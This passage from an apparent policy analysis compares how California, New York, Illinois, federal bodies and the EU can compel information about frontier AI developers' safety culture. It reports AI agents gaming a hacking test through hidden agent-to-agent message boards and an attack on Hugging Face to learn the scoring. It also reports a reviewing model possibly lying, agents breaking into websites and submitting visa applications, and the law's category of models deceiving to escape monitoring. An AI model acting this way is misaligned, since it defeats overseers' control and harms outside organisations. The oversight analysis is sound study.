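These laws place little burden on developers because they build on existing practice. According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though some give too little information. Most of the disclosures required when a developer releases a model can go in its system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. The heaviest duties apply only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The drafters wanted to warn the public of serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

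The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, traces this approach to the California governor's policy blueprint, which favoured standardised disclosures over prescriptive controls. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the original RAISE Act would burden companies with "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum in which she made this objection.

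Disclosure also needs few officials, far fewer than dedicated supervisory teams would. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which already existed to deal with disasters. New York created a new office, but WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the office announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, and that existing staff at the Department of Financial Services were helping to prepare.

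A state that never collects a developer's code or internal messages can't leak them. Both laws let companies redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, and both exempt incident reports from public-records requests. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may see reports about the risks of models a company uses internally.

Published documents also have many more readers than a supervisor's files. Rivals, customers, journalists and researchers can compare companies' promises, and SB 53's drafters expected transparency to advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". The law also makes those promises binding, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If the framework says that the testing team must approve every release, launching without the team's approval is illegal, even though no official decided that testers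 should have a veto. The company wrote the rule itself, which avoids much of the unfairness of a supervisor's discretion.

Whistleblowers can reveal some of what officials can't see. An official with the power to compel interviews still has to work out whom to interview, whereas a tester worried about a launch can come forward before anyone outside the company knows there is a problem.

Some of the laws' supporters see them as a beginning. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, said it "sets the stage for greater disclosure, learning, and legislative action", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul is already considering additions such as emergency shutdown mechanisms. The argument for going no further therefore depends more on the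 drawbacks of intrusive powers than on any claim by the drafters that disclosure is enough.

### What California's law reveals

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it reviews that work before deciding to release a model. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow these processes. Outsiders can learn from this who is supposed to be able to stop a launch.

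The duty to follow its own framework gives a developer a reason to keep its promises vague. It can be fined for ignoring a testing team's veto, but not for failing to create one. The law also gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change to the framework, so it could drop the veto, launch a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

At release, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. The tester's doubts would probably appear only if she had recorded them in an assessment and the summary's writer thought them important enough to include.

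California also requires reports about models that developers may never release to the public. The EU may struggle to obtain such reports if its rules don't apply before a model reaches the market. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential.

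#### Incidents that nobody has to report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. The theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage.

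A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Legislators narrowed some of the other categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the amendments.

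The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to report such an incident to California unless its agents had deceived it in the way the law describes. Near misses like this are especially useful for judging safety culture because they show how a company responds to a warning before anyone is hurt.

#### When a report is silent or doubtful

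The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand a fuller report. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Office can pass a report to other authorities, but it can't inspect the company's premises or order it to change its practices. A company must keep the unredacted version of a published document for five years, but the law gives the Office no right to see it.

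The state's attorney general can sue if a company fails to file a required document, makes a materially false statement or violates its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For the smallest company that the heavier duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity, but the publicity depends on someone discovering the problem. The law also exempts false statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, which could protect executives who were wrong about their company's culture.

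### What New York's new office can demand

The final RAISE Act copies much of SB 53. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill's original sponsors also wanted outside audits, but legislators had removed them in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has since required audits in its own law.

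The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will administer the Act from within the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal inquiry. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

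Large developers must also register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A court might not let DIGIT use the form to ask about the tester's objection, because the items the Act goes on to list are names, addresses, owners and contact details, even though the quoted phrase sounds almost as broad as a bank examiner's right to look into "all the affairs" of a bank. DIGIT also cannot refuse or revoke a registration, so registration gives it much less power over a developer than licensing gives a bank regulator over a bank.

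The registered contact is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from DIGIT, but the Act doesn't expressly require the company to answer them. A false answer about catastrophic risk could break the ban on misleading statements, so a cautious lawyer might advise saying as little as possible.

DIGIT's most promising power is its authority to make regulations. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that help safety and transparency, and could use them to make every large developer disclose how many employees had asked to delay a release and what happened next. The attorney general could probably sue a company that ignored the requirement. But a regulation takes time to adopt and applies to the whole industry, so it is poorly suited to following up on one doubtful report.

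#### The Department's examination powers

The Department of Financial Services examines banks under New York's Banking Law, which gives it access to the books and staff of the institutions it supervises. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and doesn't extend those powers to AI developers. DIGIT therefore appears to have the Department's supervisory experience without its right to examine.

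The Department could try to use the superintendent's general subpoena power in the Financial Services Law, but a developer would have good grounds to object because that law mainly concerns financial products and services. DIGIT must hold a hearing before it imposes a penalty over registration. Witnesses might testify there, but only about matters such as a missing or false disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty as just $1,000 a day.

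The governor's announcement in December 2025 said the new office would "assess large frontier developers". The final Act uses "assess" in that sense only once, where it lets the Department charge developers a share of its costs. DIGIT can still review what developers send, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help it study their safety frameworks. This review may expose a contradiction, but DIGIT would then have to rely on the company to explain it or pass the matter to the attorney general.

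The table shows what regulators can do under the AI laws themselves when a developer's report is incomplete or doubtful.

| | California | New York | EU, for model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | No express power to require an answer | Can send questions to a named contact, with no express duty to answer; can add reporting duties by regulation | Can require answers |
| Order changes | No | No | Yes |
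| Inspect | No | No | Can test the model; no express right to enter premises |
| Penalise | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Commission can fine up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Who can blow the whistle, and about what

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would cover an employee who tests models for these risks, but not a contractor who runs the same tests, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

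The tester must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers. Thinking that the model needs two more weeks may not meet either condition, and knowing that her colleagues are afraid to object does not. But if the company's framework promises that staff can raise concerns without fear, she could report retaliation as a breach of the framework. Her protection would then depend partly on how much her employer had promised, and how specifically.

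A whistleblower can take her concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the company retaliates and she shows that her report contributed to its decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any who are accused in the report. This could bring a tester's warning to directors who would otherwise not hear it. The records would be excellent evidence of how managers respond to bad news, but SB 53 doesn't entitle the Office of Emergency Services to see them.

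The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause. Employees in New York can instead use the state's general labour law, which also covers former employees and contractors. It protects reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public safety.

#### The European channel

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former employees. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and they can report to the authorities without telling their employer first. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, which might help a tester who thinks her company's risk assessments have become a formality.

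The AI Office opened a whistleblowing tool in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model provider. Unlike the complaints tool for AI systems, it accepts anonymous reports. The Office can send questions back through an encrypted inbox, so a tester could give something close to an interview without revealing her name. If she described internal messages, the Office could then use its information-request power to ask the company for them. A tip is therefore more useful to the AI Office than to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no such power.

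Whistleblower protection is weaker when the employee and the regulator are in different countries. Many of the people who test frontier models work in California, and SB 53 doesn't list regulators in Brussels among the recipients of protected disclosures. An American employee might also struggle to use a European country's law against her employer in the United States.

### What silence means

Officials can't choose who comes forward as a whistleblower. Someone who does may reveal as much as she would in a compelled interview, or more, because she has decided to talk. But if nobody at a company reports anything for a year, its staff may be content, or they may be too frightened to speak. Boeing's employees distrusted its reporting systems, so a regulator that relied on them would have heard least from the people whose information it needed most.

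People who come forward may also be unrepresentative. A report from one angry engineer may be true without showing how the rest of the team behaves. An interviewer can speak to ten people, including some who have no complaint, and find out whether the engineer's experience is typical. She can also ask about habits that people are unlikely to report because nobody regards them as wrong, such as setting a launch date before the tests begin.

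### Use of the channels by December 2026

As of early December, there is little public evidence of how well these channels work. California's first annual summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are not due until 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The AI Office does not appear to have published figures for its tool.

On 17 September, before the RAISE Act took effect, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged people who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to contact the state (Gurrieri, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*, 2026). They can do so through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. In November she created a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *New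 York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes it as more coordinated than anything state attorneys general had previously attempted. She has not said publicly how many tips she has received.

A few states had sued or were considering suing over AI agents that broke into other organisations' websites. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that attorneys general have generally relied on broader consumer protection laws in such cases. In Europe, the Commission had learned of some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents from press coverage, but it still had to question the companies about them.

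## The view that independent auditors and agreed access can replace compulsion

Three outside researchers had worked inside OpenAI and examined over a thousand records of what escaped agents did more than two months before the AI Office sent the company its detailed questions about them. No law required OpenAI to let the researchers in. Supporters of independent auditing can cite this as evidence that experts will learn more, and sooner, than officials with formal powers.

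Supporters of this view argue partly that private organisations have more of the needed expertise than government does. New York's AI office had barely begun hiring by September 2026, whereas a few private organisations already employ people to test frontier models. A company may also be more willing to share information with an outsider bound by confidentiality than with a government that can fine it.

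Outsiders can gain access to a frontier AI developer because the company agrees or because a law requires it to hire an auditor. Even under such a law, the company may decide much of what the auditor sees.

### Illinois: a duty to hire an auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Most of the law, Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, resembles the laws in California and New York. In a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, its sponsor, Senator Edly-Allen, argued for putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

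The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires large frontier developers, defined much as in California, to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must check compliance with section 10, which covers the developer's safety framework, its reports on new models and its public statements about catastrophic risk, and must explain any material departure from those rules. The audit report must also assess the developer's "internal controls", including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them.

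The term "empowerment" could let an auditor examine safety culture. For example, if a framework says that the head of safety must approve each launch, the auditor could ask whether she has ever withheld approval and what happened when she did. But the Act does not define "internal controls", as DLA Piper points out, and a less thorough auditor might accept an organisation chart as sufficient evidence.

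The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. That should cover the test results and the messages about a launch date. The Act does not mention interviews, so the auditor might need the company's permission to talk to the tester who wanted to delay. The auditor could argue that the Act requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, and that questioning staff is ordinary auditing practice. The audit report must describe the methods and information used, so a reader should at least be able to tell whether the auditor spoke only to managers.

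The developer can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises, and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These precautions against theft are sensible, but they make a disputed finding harder to defend, because an auditor who could not copy the tester's message may be unable to prove what it said.

#### What the state receives

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect such things as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

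DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act does exempt unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if officials obtain them, so the drafters evidently thought officials might. But to obtain them, officials would have to rely on the company's goodwill or on a power in some other law.

#### Who hires the auditor

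The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. However, no official has to approve the choice, and the developer can hire a different auditor the following year.

If an auditor finds that a developer broke its own framework, the attorney general has grounds to seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The developer therefore has a reason to choose a lenient auditor, and auditors may be lenient to win the next contract.

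### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California has tried to make auditors more trustworthy without requiring anyone to use them. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September 2026.

One of them, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers do not have to hire one. Those that do can pay the market rate, provided the payment does not depend on the findings. Each designated auditor must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence, but it does not have to disclose to them what it found at any company.

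Early drafts of the law gave developers a stronger incentive to seek an audit. One would have made certification a defence to claims that a model had injured someone or damaged property. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit relevant in court but not conclusive. This gives developers less reason to hire an auditor, but it also makes a lenient audit less likely to protect a careless company from claims by people it has harmed.

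The other law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the AI controls that companies need to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, or negotiate for a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for a year after the audit, much as federal law does for senior bank examiners, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit is finished.

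AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available, which would be very useful for judging a company's culture. If the company had kept the auditor away from its testers, for example, the auditor would have to disclose that. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to pass it to the state. The state agency can investigate an auditor accused of misconduct and remove it from the register, but this gives the agency no power to investigate the developer.

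According to a California State Assembly analysis, the 2025 version of the bill "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". The final version directs auditors to follow recognised industry standards where these exist, but still mandates no audits. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would go further by combining the two states' approaches. According to DLA Piper, the government would license and oversee the auditors that large developers hired. An auditor who could lose a licence for poor work would have to satisfy the government as well as the client.

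### Access that depends on a promise

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government, tests frontier models without statutory powers. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before a model is released. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it does not need developers' fees. But if a company declined to share its next model, the institute could not fine the company or seek a court order.

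In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make these testing agreements binding. That would have guaranteed access to the models but might not have let the institute question staff. Without a power to question staff, the institute would have had something similar to the AI Office's power to evaluate a model.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators. An evaluator who worked inside a developer all year would be a private counterpart to the resident examiner at a large American bank. She could hear about a launch while staff were still debating it, whereas an Illinois auditor might read about it months later. This makes embedding the most promising voluntary arrangement for judging a safety culture.

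How much an embedded evaluator learns will depend on her contract. It would need to let her attend the meeting where the company decides on a launch, speak to a tester without a manager present, and publish an unwelcome finding without losing her position. A company that wrote its own terms could leave out any of these and still say truthfully that it had embedded an evaluator.

The accord that leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. It includes a clause on outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary. A developer that withheld unfavourable files from its auditor might damage its reputation if anyone found out, but it would not be breaking the law.

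### The Hugging Face investigation

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the best test so far of access by agreement when they reviewed the attack on Hugging Face. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is unusually open about the terms on which they worked.

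In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. Its creators estimate that about 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into this way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the test was scored.

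#### What the investigators received

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They reached their agreement with OpenAI 16 days after the attack ended, and few regulators could act that quickly with a formal demand.

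The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search. They then took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A regulator that receives emails from a company seldom has such a good way to check whether any are missing.

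They could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said it had cut off its own researchers' access too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, though they could ask for more data.

#### What the agreement left out

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but its answer might shift some of the blame away from OpenAI.

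Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. The investigators also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or how agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted a fuller inquiry, in which independent researchers would look for the root causes of such incidents and judge whether a developer's remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

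These limits stopped the investigators from following up on some of what OpenAI's staff told them. One researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined in. Several said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anyone assessing safety culture would want to know who noticed this before July, whether they asked to stop the tests, and what their managers said. The agreed questions were all about the agents and the test, so the investigators learned very little from the nine interviews about how OpenAI responds to warnings.

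#### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. As a safeguard, the public report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on this, but they are better off than they would be without the statement.

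METR also admits that its investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. An official with a right of entry would not feel this pressure in the same way. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but the concession is substantial because their main value to the public is their independence.

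METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 in credits that the company gave it to run its models. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. A government reviewer would have had as much data to analyse, but with a separate budget could at least have used another company's model as a check.

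### Compared with a statutory reviewer

The British skilled person is a useful comparison because she too is a private expert, working under a regulator's powers.

| | Who chooses the questions | Who can refuse | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The law sets the subject and the auditor plans the work | The developer must have an audit, but might refuse interviews | The developer | The developer sees everything; the state and the public see a redacted report |
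| California's designated auditors | The developer and the auditor | The developer need not hire one | The developer, if it hires one | The developer; the state hears about methods and funding |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute, within its agreements | The developer | The government | The institute and the developer; the public sees what the institute publishes |
| Embedded evaluators and the White House accord | Depends on each agreement | The developer, at the cost of breaking a promise | Depends on each agreement | Depends on each agreement |
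| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Both sides agreed the questions; OpenAI set the dates | OpenAI | No fee, but OpenAI supplied credits | OpenAI received a fuller private report; the public saw a redacted one |
| Skilled person at a British bank | The regulator | The bank cannot, and a court can enforce its duty to help | The bank | The regulator and the bank |

The skilled person's position is stronger because the regulator commissions her, even though the bank pays. The Commission can similarly appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. A legislature that trusts METR's skills more than its own officials' could therefore combine that expertise with compulsion by sending METR in with statutory powers.

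Voluntary access also tends to work best with companies that have less need of outside scrutiny. OpenAI gave the investigators access, provided more data when they asked and accepted a report that embarrassed it. A developer whose managers punish staff for reporting bad news would be less likely to invite investigators, and a voluntary scheme could not force it to admit them. Illinois will at least require such a developer to admit an auditor from 2028. Its legislators could make the audit much more informative by giving the auditor the right to interview staff and requiring that the attorney general receive the unredacted report.

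## The view that general investigative powers already suffice

Illinois would have to amend its law to give auditors a clear right to interview a developer's staff. American officials already have that right in some circumstances, under laws that do not mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, can make an employee testify under oath about a misleading advertisement, including one for a chatbot.

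Van Loo and President Trump both consider such powers sufficient, but Van Loo wants regulators to use them to monitor technology companies, while Trump cites them as a reason to avoid new rules. In September 2026, Trump claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) noted that it was unclear which rules he meant. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that he pointed to the Defense Production Act of 1950 and to national security laws.

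The case for relying on general law is stronger than Trump's argument for it. General investigative powers cover any company, so legislators don't have to define a frontier model or choose a computing threshold. Some of these powers also let officials single out the tester in the launch case for questioning, which the AI Office cannot do when it supervises model providers.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can demand

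The FTC can order companies to file "annual or special" reports under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, under oath if it chooses. The U.S. Code's *Title 15, Commerce and Trade* lists a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" among the subjects these reports can cover. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court accepted that the FTC could demand such reports without suspecting a breach, to assure itself that companies were obeying the law. The version of the section on govinfo exempts banks, which have their own supervisors, but not AI developers.

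Unlike the AI Act, section 6(b) covers a company's "management" and "practices" in their own right, so the FTC could order every frontier developer to list the releases that staff had asked to delay and explain what happened, though each developer would write its own report. In September 2025 the FTC used section 6(b) to ask seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children.

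To question the tester directly, the FTC would use a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that it can issue before starting any proceedings. The U.S. Code (2011) allows the FTC to demand documents, written answers or oral testimony if it has "reason to believe" that someone may have information relevant to unfair or deceptive practices or antitrust violations. It doesn't need to suspect the tester herself of wrongdoing. It could also question her after she resigned, whereas the ECB would need a former employee's consent.

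The U.S. Code requires each FTC civil investigative demand to state the nature of the alleged violation and the law that applies. The FTC can't avoid this by sending a section 6(b) order instead, because it must follow the same procedure whenever it investigates unfair or deceptive practices.

The FTC can check a developer's claim to customers that its safety team approves every model. If the tester's objection never reached anyone who could act on it, her testimony might help show that the claim was misleading. A poor safety culture is not in itself unfair or deceptive, so the FTC has less to investigate if a developer promises nothing. It could still call a practice unfair if it was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, but a leak of users' data fits that test better than a tester's unspoken doubts.

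### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that they cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Her source said the FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

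The FTC could use these demands to obtain evidence that METR's agreement with OpenAI left out, such as the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It could also demand the private version of METR's report. The FTC does not need OpenAI to agree to the questions or the dates, which is a considerable advantage over access by consent.

The marketing materials suggest that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports. An investigation of liability might establish who approved a test and what warnings they received, but investigators would have less reason to examine whether the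 rest of the staff felt able to object. If the findings at Boeing are any guide, executives are also the people most likely to misjudge whether staff feel able to object.

In July 2023 the Washington Post published an earlier FTC demand, 20 pages long, that asked OpenAI, among many other things, how it assessed risks before releasing a model. The demand led to little public information, and no public case against the company seems to have followed.

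### State attorneys general and Congress

State attorneys general have their own subpoena powers. California's attorney general can summon witnesses and documents for investigations within the state Department of Justice's jurisdiction, and New York's can do so when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business. AI laws make these general powers more useful because a possible breach of an AI law can justify a subpoena. If a developer may have broken the safety framework that SB 53 makes binding, California's attorney general has a legal purpose for a subpoena and could probably question the tester. Illinois's attorney general might similarly use a subpoena to obtain an unredacted audit report.

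Officials can also obtain testimony by suing, since each side in a lawsuit can normally question witnesses under oath before trial. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. According to Curi, the case is about whether the company misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety, so a judge might not allow questions about tests of an unreleased model.

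Congress has the most freedom over what to ask. A committee needs a legitimate legislative purpose to issue a subpoena but does not need to suspect a breach, and Congress could plainly legislate on how AI companies treat safety objections. A witness who refuses to appear can go to prison for up to a year, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

The best precedent for the view that general powers are enough is the House transportation committee's investigation of Boeing's safety culture, which examined two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed staff. Their 2020 report blamed, among other things, production pressure and a "culture of concealment". However, the investigation took 18 months and began after the crashes.

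In September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Congressional inquiries usually begin with letters, which a company can ignore without breaking the law. To compel an answer, Hawley would need a subpoena from a committee or subcommittee, and the majority party normally controls those. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44, so Hawley, a Republican, will have less control from January. Democrats have promised investigations of their own, including into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. These could produce valuable testimony, but a new committee chair may have no interest in the previous chair's questions.

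### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

On paper, section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) comes closest to a bank examiner's powers. It allows the President to require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony from "any person". Wilful refusal carries up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. An official could in principle enter a developer's office, read messages about a launch and question a tester under oath without suspecting a breach.

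The main restriction is that the information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, which concerns industry's capacity to support national defence. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so questions about a model that could attack a power grid would probably qualify. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and check that no other agency already has adequate data.

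President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to make companies developing the most powerful models report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and their safety test results. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported in January that the companies were about to start reporting.

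In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Each quarter, a company would have had to say whether it planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster within the next six months. Officials would then have sent it questions, with 30 days to reply, and could have asked for clarification within seven days. The questions could have covered the safety and reliability of its models, so officials could arguably have asked how the company decided whether to launch a model.

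Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. According to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 in force. There is no public sign that his administration has since used section 705 to question a frontier developer.

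The Act was due to expire in December 2026. As worded, section 705 allows the President to collect information for two years after the Act expires, but an official would find it hard to explain what the information was for. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A developer could make a similar complaint if officials used a defence law to ask whether its staff felt able to speak up.

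| Power | What officials need | Access to the tester | Main weakness for judging culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC section 6(b) order | No suspected breach | None; the company reports in writing | The company controls the account |
| FTC civil investigative demand | A possible violation of consumer or antitrust law | Sworn testimony | Questions must relate to that violation |
| State attorney general's subpoena | A subject within state law | Usually sworn testimony | Depends on each state's law |
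| Congressional subpoena | A legislative purpose | Sworn testimony | Depends on committee politics |
| Section 705 | A purpose under the Defense Production Act | Sworn testimony | Depends on the President; untested in court for this use |

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Its first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the Force responded by telling developers they must disclose incidents immediately. The Force called this mandatory, but its statement gave no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*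 (Aydogan, 2026).

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, giving it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A day later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten practices are all voluntary, but they include notifying the government and retaining evidence, which would help anyone who later subpoenaed the developer.

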